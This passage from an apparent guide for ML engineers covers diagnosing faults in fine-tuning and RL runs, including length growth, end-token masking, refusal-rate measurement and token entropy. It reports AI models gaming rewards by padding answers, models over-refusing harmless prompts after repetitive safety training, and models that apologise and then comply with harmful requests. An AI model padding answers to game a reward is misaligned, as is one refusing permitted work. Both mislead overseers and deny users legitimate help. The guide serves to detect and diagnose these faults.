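Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and the reward is highest when $|y|$ equals the target $L$, which was 156 tokens on WebGPT. A panel of simulated judges, built on OpenAI models, compared each trained model's answers with answers from before reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, the judges preferred the length-only model's answers 56% of the time and those of the model trained on the real reward model 58% of the time. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

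Any preference the judges have for long answers can't fully explain the length-only model's win rate. Its answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. When the team sampled eight answers from the original WebGPT model and kept the longest, those answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the length-only model had to reach the target length by adding description. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it barely changed on Stack.

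Monitoring length can miss even a severely corrupted reward. A reward that ignores content altogether lengthened WebGPT answers by only 18% and Stack answers by 24%. Both increases are below the 30% threshold for investigation in von Csefalvay's rule of thumb, and the judges approved of the results.

Countermeasures helped only partly. Tripling the KL penalty brought WebGPT answers down to 120 tokens, but the judges preferred the standard run. Every intervention that trained successfully still left answers longer than at the start, and earned less reward than the standard run. The team traced the problem to the reward models, whose scores had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 with length. Balancing the WebGPT preference data by length removed the correlation. It also cut the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, evidently because much of what the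 model had learned was length.

These experiments date from 2023, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to present-day reward models. Before training starts, teams can test their own reward model by sampling several answers to each of a few hundred prompts, scoring them, and computing the correlation between score and length within each prompt. A correlation near zero on the starting model's answers is reassuring but not conclusive, because training may produce kinds of padding that the sample didn't contain.

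### A loss divided by answer length

When an automatic checker supplies the reward, there is no reward model to prefer long answers. Length often rises anyway, and one possible cause is a single division in the loss. GRPO maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{c_{i,1}+c_{i,2}+\dots+c_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|}\right],$$

where

$$c_{i,t}=\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\Big).$$

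Here $y_1,\dots,y_G$ are the model's answers to one prompt, $\hat A_i$ is the advantage of answer $i$, and $c_{i,t}$ is the contribution of its token $t$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new model's probability for token $t$ divided by the probability under the model that generated the answer, and the clip limits how far one update can push this ratio. Dividing by $|y_i|$, the number of tokens in the answer, averages the contributions.

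Suppose two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. Each token carries a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. Training therefore discourages every step of the short answer ten times as strongly, including the decision to stop. If both answers are right, the signs reverse and training encourages the short one's steps more strongly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias towards shorter right answers and longer wrong ones in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

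The gradient shows what the algorithm is really maximising. At the first update after sampling, every ratio equals 1, and

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat A_i}{|y_i|}\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)\right].$$

A correct policy gradient would multiply $\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$ by the advantage alone. Dividing by length shrinks each answer's effective advantage in proportion to its length. A wrong answer of 100 tokens gets a penalty of 0.01 and one of 1,000 tokens gets 0.001, so a model that can't solve a problem can reduce its penalty by writing more. Dividing by a constant instead, such as the length cap, gives every token in both answers the same weight. Liu and colleagues' method, Dr. GRPO, makes this change and also drops the division by the standard deviation of rewards.

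Dividing the loss by answer length is part of the published GRPO formula, but it is a bug in PPO, whose objective contains no such division. Liu and colleagues found this bug in all five open-source implementations they examined (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero). They suspect it is a habit left over from pretraining, where programs pack text into blocks of fixed length and dividing by that length is harmless. The bug can show up in output length but not in the loss curve, because the loss itself contains the error.

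They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition maths, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew in both runs while reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, whereas Dr. GRPO limited the growth and left wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same difference. Many researchers had taken growing answers as a sign that models were learning to reason at length, but this experiment showed that at least part of the growth could come from the loss.

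### How much the division matters

Later studies disagree about the size of the effect, and some disagree about the cause. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, accept the derivation but judge the effect under GRPO "not very significant", because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. For example, if two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so each group's advantages total about 3.46 in absolute value. The two pressures then roughly cancel if right and wrong answers are equally long, but not if wrong answers are much longer, as they were for the small DeepSeek model above.

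Fatemi and colleagues object that the derivation considers only the larger divisor, when longer answers also add more terms to the sum. This objection seems weak because the log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a correct gradient needs those extra terms, and the division cancels them out. Their own explanation is more useful. When an answer has a negative advantage, making its end token less likely reduces the loss, which encourages longer answers with or without the division.

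They tested a similar idea with PPO by training the small DeepSeek model on four olympiad problems it could never solve, so every answer earned −0.5. Length rose and the loss fell together. By their analysis, the average loss for an answer of $T$ tokens is roughly proportional to

$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)},$$

where $R$ is the final reward minus the value the model expected just before the end, and $\lambda$ is a PPO setting, often 0.95. With $R=-0.5$, the loss is 0.002 at 5,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. The loss curve shows a 50% improvement although the model hasn't solved anything. Their PPO loss averages over the tokens of each answer, so the experiment fits the explanation by Liu and colleagues as well as their own.

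In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) point to a different feature of GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whether it was a decisive step or padding. They argue that this uniform credit, combined with the scaling by length, drives the growth. If so, removing the division would only partly prevent it.

A small result from Mu and colleagues fits that view. They trained one copy of the small DeepSeek model only on its right answers and another only on its wrong ones. On AIME 2024, an 8,192-token cap at evaluation lowered the right-answers model's accuracy by 3.8 points and the wrong-answers model's by 5.3, as one would expect if learning from wrong answers makes a model wordier. When they removed the division and repeated the training, the drops were 3.7 and 4.9 points, so most of the gap remained. Accuracy without the tight cap changed by less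 than 2 points either way. But they reported no lengths for these runs, and the drop in accuracy under a cap is only a rough proxy for length.

The choice of starting model may explain part of the disagreement. The bias arises only when answers to the same prompt vary in length, because if they are all equally long, the division is by a constant. Nohara and colleagues measured this variation as the standard deviation of length divided by its mean, within each prompt. It was 1.10 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and 0.45 for the small DeepSeek model. GRPO was unstable on the Qwen3 model, where wrong answers grew much longer than right ones, and stable on the DeepSeek model. The clearest evidence for the bias also comes from base models, while Mu and colleagues started from models that had already learned to reason.

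The related method GSPO can make answers shorter instead. It computes one probability ratio per answer rather than one per token, but still divides by length. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with each method under otherwise identical settings, and answers grew with GRPO but shrank steadily with GSPO. They argue that GSPO's clipping discards whole answers, more of them wrong than right, so the preference for short right answers dominates. To correct this, they multiply each answer's loss by the answer's length. With the correction, answers on text-only maths averaged 3,940 tokens instead of 2,611 for one model and 11,014 instead of 6,757 for another.

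Verma describes almost the same multiplication as a bug. In TRL, switching on the sequence-level ratio while keeping the default loss type expands an array from one value per answer to one value per token, which multiplies each advantage by the answer's token count. Apart from a factor that is constant within a batch, this is the correction that Liu, Yin and colleagues propose. But a team that wanted standard GSPO would be training on an objective it didn't choose, and longer answers would be one of the few visible signs.

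Verma also gives advice that conflicts with the derivation. When answers grow longer without becoming more accurate, he recommends averaging the loss within each answer and then across answers, which again divides by $|y_i|$. He warns against dividing the whole batch's loss by its total number of tokens, but that method gives every token the same divisor and doesn't favour long wrong answers. If a configuration file mentions "length-normalised loss", it is therefore worth checking what the code divides by.

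### A model that never learns to stop

A model stops writing by producing an end token, and it has to learn when to do so. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers usually mask the user's questions, meaning they exclude those tokens from the loss, so that the model learns to write only the answers. If the mask also covers the end token, nothing in training teaches the model to stop.

It is easy to leave the end token out of the loss by accident. Examples in a batch need equal lengths, so the program fills the short ones with a padding token and masks the padding to exclude it from the loss. If an engineer reuses the end token as the padding token, a mask that covers every padding token also covers the real end of each answer. Training and validation loss still look normal, because neither measures how well the model predicts the end token.

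If the fine-tuned model finishes its real answer after 300 tokens and then has a 0.1% chance of stopping at each further position, it will reach a 1,024-token limit 48% of the time. After a correct answer, it would repeat itself, start a new question or write the user's next message. This filler is often easy to predict, so it may also lower the average token entropy.

The best documented fault of this kind affects the whole answer, not just the end token. Verma found that the chat template of Qwen3.5, an openly available model, lacks the markers that TRL uses to locate the assistant's text. When TRL is set to train only on that text, it either stops with an error or masks every token. If it masks every token, the run continues and the loss can look plausible, but the model learns nothing. Output length should then stay the same as before training, which is suspicious if the training examples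 are much longer or shorter than the model's usual answers.

The opposite mistake is to mask nothing, so that an agent (a model that works by calling tools such as a browser) learns to imitate the tools' replies as well as its own turns. Verma warns that such a model will invent results instead of waiting for them. Its answers would tend to get longer, because it keeps writing when it should stop for the tool to reply.

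Two checks catch most of these faults before the full run begins. The first is to print one training example with its mask and confirm that the loss covers the answer and its end token, and nothing from the user or a tool. Verma recommends having the program halt if the mask selects no tokens, but that alone would miss a masked end token. The second is to do a short trial run and confirm that the probability the model gives to the end token, measured where the reference answers end, has risen well above its starting value. A changed chat template can cause the same symptom even when the model is good, so the team should also confirm that the generation engine stops at the end token used in training.

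### When answers get shorter

Shorter answers are often harmless. Fatemi and colleagues note that reinforcement learning on maths frequently shortens answers at first without lowering accuracy. They also shorten answers deliberately, using a second phase of training on problems the model can sometimes solve. Even the vision-language model whose answers shrank did fairly well, averaging 43.6% on six benchmarks after GSPO, compared with 39.2% before training and 44.0% after GRPO.

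In one run by Nohara and colleagues, though, length fell along with scores on two maths benchmarks. They generated answers to 512 prompts at a time and split them into groups of 32 prompts for successive updates, so the later updates used answers from an outdated version of the model. During this run, the probabilities computed by the generation engine also drifted away from those computed by the trainer. Sampling 64 prompts at a time and making a single update kept the scores stable, and length then rose throughout.

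The training data can reverse the trend in output length even when the code has no fault. Liu, Yin and colleagues found that answers shrank under GSPO when they trained on a general collection of visual reasoning problems, and grew when they added harder maths questions. If length starts to change when the data mix changes, the fixed prompt panel therefore needs checking before anyone looks for bugs.

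### Growth that earns more correct answers

Longer reasoning can be worthwhile. The 11,014-token model above, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, scored 83.6% on AIME 2024 and 76.3% on AIME 2025. The version trained with ordinary GSPO, which gave shorter answers, scored 76.7% and 59.2%. These scores are the evidence of the first model's greater ability, though Liu, Yin and colleagues treat the faster growth in length as a sign of ability in itself.

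Longer answers improve accuracy only up to a point, and that point depends on the task. Nohara and colleagues trained many versions of three small models with length penalties of varying strength. For a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters, the best penalised version scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. On AIME 2025, the hardest of their maths tests, accuracy across versions of the same model rose almost continuously with length, from 13.3% to 21.5%.

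They also sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right. This majority-vote accuracy kept rising with length even where the accuracy of individual answers had levelled off or declined, because the answers varied more but the most common one became more reliable. The model with longer outputs may therefore suit a team that takes a majority vote over many samples, but probably not one that shows users a single answer.

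### Telling the causes apart

The quickest summary is tokens per correct answer, which is the average length divided by accuracy. For the 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, it was about 27,000 in the best penalised version and more than 61,000 without a penalty. But it can rise in a healthy run too. If the logged lengths of the 30-billion-parameter model apply to AIME 2024, the better version used about 13,200 tokens per correct answer and the weaker one 8,800. The ratio measures efficiency, so a rise can justify an alarm only when accuracy is flat or falling.

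Comparing checkpoints at matched length shows whether anything besides length has improved. The bucket formula from the reward-model experiments works just as well with accuracy in place of reward, and it is more reliable when each prompt has several answers and you compare answers to the same prompt. A result near zero means that length accounts for the gain, which is a strong reason for suspicion if the gain is in a reward model's score. If the gain is in verified correct answers, the growth in length can be healthy, because longer working may have helped the model solve more problems.

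The table shows the pattern each mechanism should produce if it acts alone and the training recipe has no length penalty, since a penalty could hide growth in output length.

| Cause | Right answers | Wrong answers | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model favours length | longer | longer | reward gain at matched length is small |
| Loss divided by answer length | steady or shorter | longer | growth slows with a constant divisor |
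| End token masked | extra text after the result | extra text after the result | end-token probability stays low where reference answers end |
| Longer reasoning pays | longer, mostly on hard problems | often longer too | accuracy on the fixed panel rises under a generous cap |

Counting the tokens after the final result is an easy way to find an end-token fault, since the other causes mostly add text before the result. Dividing the loss by length is harder to confirm as the cause from the answers alone, because hard problems also produce long wrong answers in a sound run. The most direct test is to train two copies from a checkpoint saved before the growth, one with the original loss and one with a constant divisor. The constant should keep the average size of the updates about the same, since otherwise the comparison also changes the effective learning rate.

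## Refusal rate: counting refusals and reading a rise or fall

Changing either the requests or the definition of a refusal can shift a measured refusal rate by ten points or more, even if the model stays the same.

### A harmful panel and a harmless one

The harmful panel contains requests the model should refuse. SORRY-Bench, a public example, has 440, ten in each of 44 categories that range from hate speech to unqualified medical advice. The harmless panel measures false refusals, so its prompts should sound dangerous. The best-known example is XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones for contrast. The harmless prompts use alarming words in innocent senses, such as killing a process, which means stopping a computer program (*CourtGuard*, 2026). *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a small Llama model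 refusing another prompt, which asks how to smash an exam.

A test that used only ordinary harmless requests would miss this problem. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two add-on defences against misuse. With either one, the model refused fewer than 1% of standard science, maths and coding questions. Without a defence, it refused 12.22% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and the two defences raised that rate by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points.

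XSTest is getting old, and *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that it may be less challenging for recent models. *TERM* (2026) uses XSTest alongside OKTest, which adds 300 harmless prompts. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces XSB, a larger successor to XSTest with 340 harmless and 240 harmful prompts, and a companion set of multi-turn conversations.

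A refusal rate pooled across harmful and harmless prompts can change little even when the rate for each kind changes a lot. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned five models on harmful examples. Before training, the models complied with 52% of harmful coding requests on average and refused 4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Afterwards, they complied with 95% and refused 59%. If every harmful request they didn't comply with counts as a refusal, the pooled rate on an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts would have risen from 26% to 32%. An engineer who saw only that rate might have concluded that the models had become slightly more cautious.

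### Matching stock phrases

The detector that needs the least compute searches each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It gives the same result every time, and it works well if the model words its refusals in the usual way. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching gave the same label as the human consensus for 90.0% of answers to XSTest prompts. Pairs of the three human annotators agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of answers, so phrase matching did about as well as the least consistent pair.

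The phrase list did much worse on a more varied sample. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked 200 answers from 32 models. Of the answers the list flagged as refusals, 93.0% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 real refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly.

This is a serious weakness in a training monitor, because fine-tuning changes how a model words things. Suppose a model refuses 90% of a panel of harmful prompts throughout a run. At first the phrase list catches 95% of these refusals, so the measured refusal rate is 86%. Later the model adopts a gentler style and the list catches only 56% of them, so the measured rate falls to 50% even though the model refuses as often as before.

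A phrase list may also undercount refusals by the original pretrained model, which would distort comparisons with it. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured false refusals on XSTest with a phrase list and with LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier. LlamaGuard-3 usually reported fewer than the phrase list on fine-tuned Gemma models, but more on the pretrained model (3.2% against 0.4%). This is probably because a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions doesn't use the stock phrases.

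Phrase lists also flag answers that aren't refusals. The list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I don't" and "I do not", which appear in many helpful replies, so the study also used human review.

### Asking a classifier or another model

A classifier trained to recognise refusals handles unusual wording better than phrase matching. WildGuard, an open classifier, matched the human consensus on 96.3% of the XSTest answers above. On the 200 mixed answers, the judge supplied with SORRY-Bench was 90.0% accurate and identified 92.6% of the refusals, while phrase matching was 77.5% accurate.

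A general-purpose chat model with written instructions can do the same job. *Blind Refusal* (2026) used one to sort answers into helping, deflecting and refusing, and compared its labels with those of two human reviewers on 200 cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89 with one reviewer and 0.93 with the other. *Think Before Refusal* warns that a judge prone to false refusals may decline to judge. The program should record such cases separately and not count them as refusals by the model under test.

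Even an accurate judge can badly misstate a low rate. If $\pi$ is the true share of refusals, $s$ the share of refusals that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of other answers that it wrongly flags, then the reported rate is

$$m = s\pi + f(1-\pi).$$

*CompOrca* (2026) ran WildGuard on 4.23 million instruction-and-answer pairs. Measured against the study's own labels, WildGuard caught 96.8% of the answers that failed to comply, but only 19.5% of the answers it flagged had failed to comply. Such answers made up just 1.28% of the data, so most of the flags came from wrongly flagging a small share of the compliant answers. The figures imply that this share, $f$, was about 5%.

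With that judge, if the model refused 2% of prompts on a harmless panel, the reported rate would be 7%. If the true rate rose to 5%, the reported rate would rise to nearly 10%. Both reported rates are far too high, but the reported increase of 2.7 points is close to the true increase of 3. A team can therefore use an imperfect judge to compare two checkpoints, provided the judge makes the same errors on both. The team can check this by labeling about 100 answers from each checkpoint by hand.

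### The probability of a refusal opening

The third method doesn't need the model to write anything. It asks how much probability the model gives to beginning its answer with a refusal. Let $R$ be a list of openings, such as "I can't help", and let $r_t$ be token $t$ of the opening $r$. Then

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{r\in R}\ \prod_{t=1}^{|r|} \pi(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is now the model and $r_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. No opening on the list should be the start of another, because the sum would then count some answers twice. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the calculation has to start where the answer does.

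Tian and colleagues used 22 openings and 48 harmful requests. Across the five models, the average probability of a refusal opening was between 0.52 and 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning and between 0.03 and 0.07 afterwards.

The probability of a refusal opening can change before the visible refusal rate does. At temperature 0, the model always writes the most probable next token. Suppose a refusal opening has a probability of 0.95 at one checkpoint and 0.55 at a later one, and "Sure" has the rest. The model refuses both times, so the visible rate stays the same even though the model is now close to complying. At temperature 1, the visible rate follows the probability on average, so the probability's only advantage is that it is less noisy.

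The advantage is larger on the harmless panel. Suppose the average probability of a refusal opening rises a hundredfold, from 0.00001 to 0.001. The expected number of refusals on 500 prompts would then be only 0.5, and the team would see none about 61% of the time. A plot of the logarithm of the probability would show the rise clearly.

There is little direct evidence that refusal probability gives an early warning. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two wordings of the same harmless requests, the second chosen to make refusal more likely. In 658 cases the model did not detectably refuse even the second wording, but in 99.7% of these it gave a fixed refusal sentence a higher probability than under the first. That percentage isn't surprising, since the team selected the wordings for this effect, but it shows that the probability can rise while the count stays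 at zero. The study compared prompts on one checkpoint rather than checkpoints from one training run, so the claim that the probability moves first during training rests mainly on the arithmetic.

A model that opens its response with a refusal also won't necessarily refuse the request. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned one model on a different harmful dataset and sent it 110 harmful requests, which they grouped by the initial probability of refusal.

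| Initial probability of refusal | Requests | Began by refusing, then gave harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

In 83 of the 110 cases, the model apologised and then did what the user had asked. A plot of opening probabilities would have looked reassuring, and a phrase list would have counted most of these answers as refusals. Only a judge that reads the whole answer and scores what comes after the apology can catch this. It is probably best to compute the opening probability at every checkpoint, since this takes almost no compute, and to run a judge on complete answers less often.

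### When the model refuses fewer harmful requests

The refusal rate on the harmful panel can fall even when the training data is harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Qi and colleagues discovered this in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions, and both models then gave more harmful answers.

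Fraser and colleagues repeated the experiment with small Llama and Mistral models and about 14,600 examples from each collection, after removing questions related to safety. They trained for five passes over the data, using five random seeds. The harmfulness score, which is the share of SORRY-Bench's 440 requests that the model fulfils, rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) also found that harmfulness rose in Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on grade-school maths, sentiment labels and code.

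Wang and colleagues got a much milder result in October 2026. They fine-tuned three more recent chat models on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples and had a judge rate the answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). On AdvBench, a standard set of 520 such requests, the average rating after training was between 1.00 and 1.13. The studies used different models, different ways of scoring harm and different amounts of data (more than ten times as much in the earlier experiment), and any of these could explain the gap. Harmless data may or may not weaken refusals, so a team has to measure the effect on its own model.

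The content of the harmless data also matters. Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself and then trained it on its own answers. Refusals weakened far less than after training on the human-written answers, and after one pass over Dolly the model was slightly safer than before training. The training procedure was the same, so the unfamiliar answers must have caused most of the weakening.

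Wang and colleagues also built a set of harmless examples that did much more harm. After training on them, the three models had average ratings between 2.08 and 2.82 on AdvBench, though a content filter had flagged none of the examples. They suggest that a model which learns to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can start answering harmful ones too. If so, a team that trains its model out of false refusals risks lowering the refusal rate on the harmful panel, and should measure both panels during that work.

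Openly harmful data has the largest effect. In the five-model study, 300 examples raised compliance from 52% to 95%. The examples that did the most damage to coding safety weren't about code, so neither a harmful panel restricted to the training topic nor a filter that looks only for harmful code can be relied on to reveal the source of a fault. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on only ten harmful examples. The internal activity associated with refusing weakened steadily during training as harmful compliance rose, so frequent checkpoints have some chance of catching such a decline partway.

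The models in these experiments could still recognise harmful requests after fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three of their models, and it separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well after fine-tuning as before. Its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one) stayed above 0.97 in the late layers. Testing whether the model can label requests as harmful would have missed the problem, so a team has to send the model harmful requests and check whether it refuses them.

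### When the model refuses more harmless requests

Safety training can cause false refusals because its examples are so repetitive. Liu, Zhou and colleagues compared the answers in three safety datasets with those in ordinary instruction data. In the most repetitive safety dataset, only 4.8% of two-word sequences were distinct, against 20.5% in the ordinary data. They argue that a model quickly memorises the stock refusal and then produces it whenever a prompt resembles those paired with it in training.

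They tested this by fine-tuning a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on mixtures with increasing shares of safety data. As the share rose from 0% to 40%, false refusals on XSTest rose from 63% to 84%. These levels are hard to believe, since a model fine-tuned without safety data shouldn't decline most harmless questions. The paper also defines the rate unusually, as the "precision" of rejecting harmless prompts. The upward trend is more credible than the exact figures, although the rate fell from 86% at 50% safety data to 81% at 70%, before reaching 97% at 100%.

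Repetition doesn't always lead to rates this high. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that a model trained with a fixed refusal as its target refused 9.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts and 76.0% of its harmful ones. The two experiments used different models and data, so we can't tell from them what kept the rate down in the second.

In reinforcement learning, a lopsided reward could have the same effect. If the model earns points for refusing harmful requests and loses none for refusing harmless ones, it can get the maximum safety score by refusing everything. The reward curve would look excellent, but the refusal rate on the harmless panel would rise.

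In the five-model study, false refusals rose from 4% to 59% even though the models had trained only on harmful requests with compliant answers, which one would expect to make a model comply with everything. The rate leaves out unusable answers, so it would be inflated if a model wrote a lot of nonsense. But the average score on a standard coding test fell only from 42% to 38%, so most of the models were evidently still working. Whatever the cause, a rise in false refusals doesn't prove that the run contains too much safety data.

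### How much refusal scores vary by chance

A difference of several points between two runs may be due to chance. Fraser and colleagues trained each model five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The largest gap was for a Llama model after four passes over Dolly, which had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Some of that gap comes from the limited number of prompts. At a rate near 78%, a test of 440 prompts has a standard error of 2 points, so five readings would typically span about 5 points even if the models were equally safe. The remaining 4 points suggest that the runs did differ, though this was the most extreme of many comparisons. A team with only one earlier run couldn't tell from a gap this size whether the dataset was corrupted or the seed was unlucky, which is another reason to collect several healthy runs.

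Sampling also adds variation. When Fraser and colleagues ran the benchmark five times on the same model at temperature 0.7, the score varied between runs, more so for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama model, asked to insult a group of students, scolded the user in one sample and wrote a racist reply in another. Averaging over several samples per prompt gives a steadier rate, as does using the opening probability.

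The fine-tuned Llama models had higher average harmfulness at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. The ranges for individual Llama runs overlapped so much that a single run could have suggested the opposite. A fixed temperature makes checkpoints comparable, but the team should also test the temperatures its users can choose.

The judge's scores can vary too. Tian and colleagues had their judge score each answer to a harmful request three times and kept the median, which takes little compute compared with training the model.

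### How harmful the answers are

Refusal rate counts all responses that aren't refusals the same way, whether or not they are harmful. Fraser and colleagues used Perspective, Google's tool for rating the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, to score the responses in which their models didn't refuse a hate-speech request. When asked for insults to use on a relative, a Llama model wrote a harmless remark about the economy that scored 0.040, and a Mistral model wrote real insults that scored 0.899. SORRY-Bench's judge counted both as fulfilling the request.

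As fine-tuning on Dolly continued, the Mistral model's answers became more toxic on average, and its worst answers became much worse. The Llama model's average toxicity changed little, although it was fulfilling more requests. Both models were also refusing less often, so the experiment shows that toxicity and refusals can move separately, but not that toxicity can rise while refusals hold steady. Such a rise would matter because the refusal rate wouldn't reveal it. For example, if a model refuses 80% of a harmful panel throughout a run while the average severity of its other answers rises from 0.1 to 0.5, total harm increases fivefold.

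A team should plot the average severity of non-refused answers next to the refusal rate. When the model refuses nearly everything, that average is very noisy because it is based on only a handful of answers, and reading those answers is more useful.

### Changes that the developers intended

In 2025, with GPT-5, OpenAI began training its models to give what it calls safe completions, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. When a request could be misused, the model gives whatever part of the answer is safe, such as general principles without the operational details, so the refusal rate falls by design.

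Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and gives harmful answers to the other 10. After training on safe completions, it refuses 40, gives safe partial answers to 52 and harmful answers to 8. The drop in refusal rate from 90% to 40% would trigger an alarm based on refusals, but the model has become slightly safer because it gives fewer harmful answers.

The fall may not appear, depending on how the judge treats partial answers. The written rules in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) count a response as a refusal if it stays on topic but omits the dangerous specifics, or if it deflects and contains nothing useful. Under these rules, the refusal rate in the example would go from 90% to 92%. With a phrase list, the second figure would probably be 40%.

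Judges are also weakest on partial answers. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports agreement of 97.21% on outright refusals, 78.57% on compliance and only 48.57% on partial refusals. Partial refusals made up under 10% of the answers in that study, so the errors hardly affected its overall accuracy, but they could be the majority in a model trained on safe completions. It is safer to report three rates (refusals, partial answers and full answers) and judge separately whether each answer contains anything harmful.

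Intended changes are much easier to recognise if the team writes them down before the run. A note such as "false refusals should fall from 8% to about 3%, and harmful answers should not rise" takes a minute to write. Without it, someone will nearly always find a reason afterwards to call a change desirable.

### Reading the two panels together

The table applies only if the changes exceed the variation between healthy runs and the prompts, settings and judge have stayed the same. A rate can also be "flat" because it has no room to move. For example, if a model refuses only 1% of the harmless panel, that rate can't fall much.

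| Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Likely explanation | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| fall | fall | general loss of refusals, a move to safe completions, or new wording that the detector misses | how harmful the new answers are |
| fall | flat | harmful or unsuitable training data | source of the latest data, and severity |
| fall | rise | reversed labels or reward, or harmful data | sign of the reward, and a sample of the labels |
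| flat | fall | successful repair of false refusals | refusal-opening probability on the harmful panel |
| flat | flat | no fault, or one that doesn't affect willingness to answer | severity of the answers that get through |
| flat | rise | repetitive safety data, or a reward with no penalty for false refusals | share of refusals in the training data |
| rise | fall or flat | successful safety training | whether panel prompts have leaked into the training data |
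| rise | rise | too much safety data, or a reward for refusing in general | usefulness on ordinary tasks |

The third row deserves the fastest response, because hardly anyone would want a model that helps with more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. The first row is the hardest to interpret, because the cause could be anything from a serious fault to a deliberate improvement, and refusal rates alone can't distinguish between them. The fifth row is less reassuring than it looks, because some corrupted models still refuse as before but misbehave in other ways.

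## Token entropy: collapse, explosion and healthy decline

Token entropy falls in most reinforcement learning runs, including successful ones, so a falling curve alone isn't a reason to stop training. To tell healthy decline from collapse, a team needs to know what its program averages when it computes entropy and what raises or lowers that average.

### From one position to a whole batch

Each possible next token contributes $-p\log p$ to the entropy $H$ at its position. Suppose there are only four possible tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first contributes 0.25 nats and the others 0.23 each, for a total entropy of 0.94. If training changes the probabilities to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.17. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy, about 2.6 before the change and 1.2 after.

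Programs average token entropy in two ways. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, averages over all tokens in the batch. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) averages within each answer and then across answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. If one answer has 100 tokens at 0.6 nats and another has 900 at 0.2, the first method gives 0.24 and the second 0.40. A software update that switches methods can therefore look like a sudden change in the model.

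Calculating entropy exactly requires the whole next-token distribution, which the trainer already has. Generation engines often return only part of it, so a team measuring entropy on a prompt panel may have to estimate it from the probabilities of the sampled tokens or of the $k$ most likely tokens at each position.

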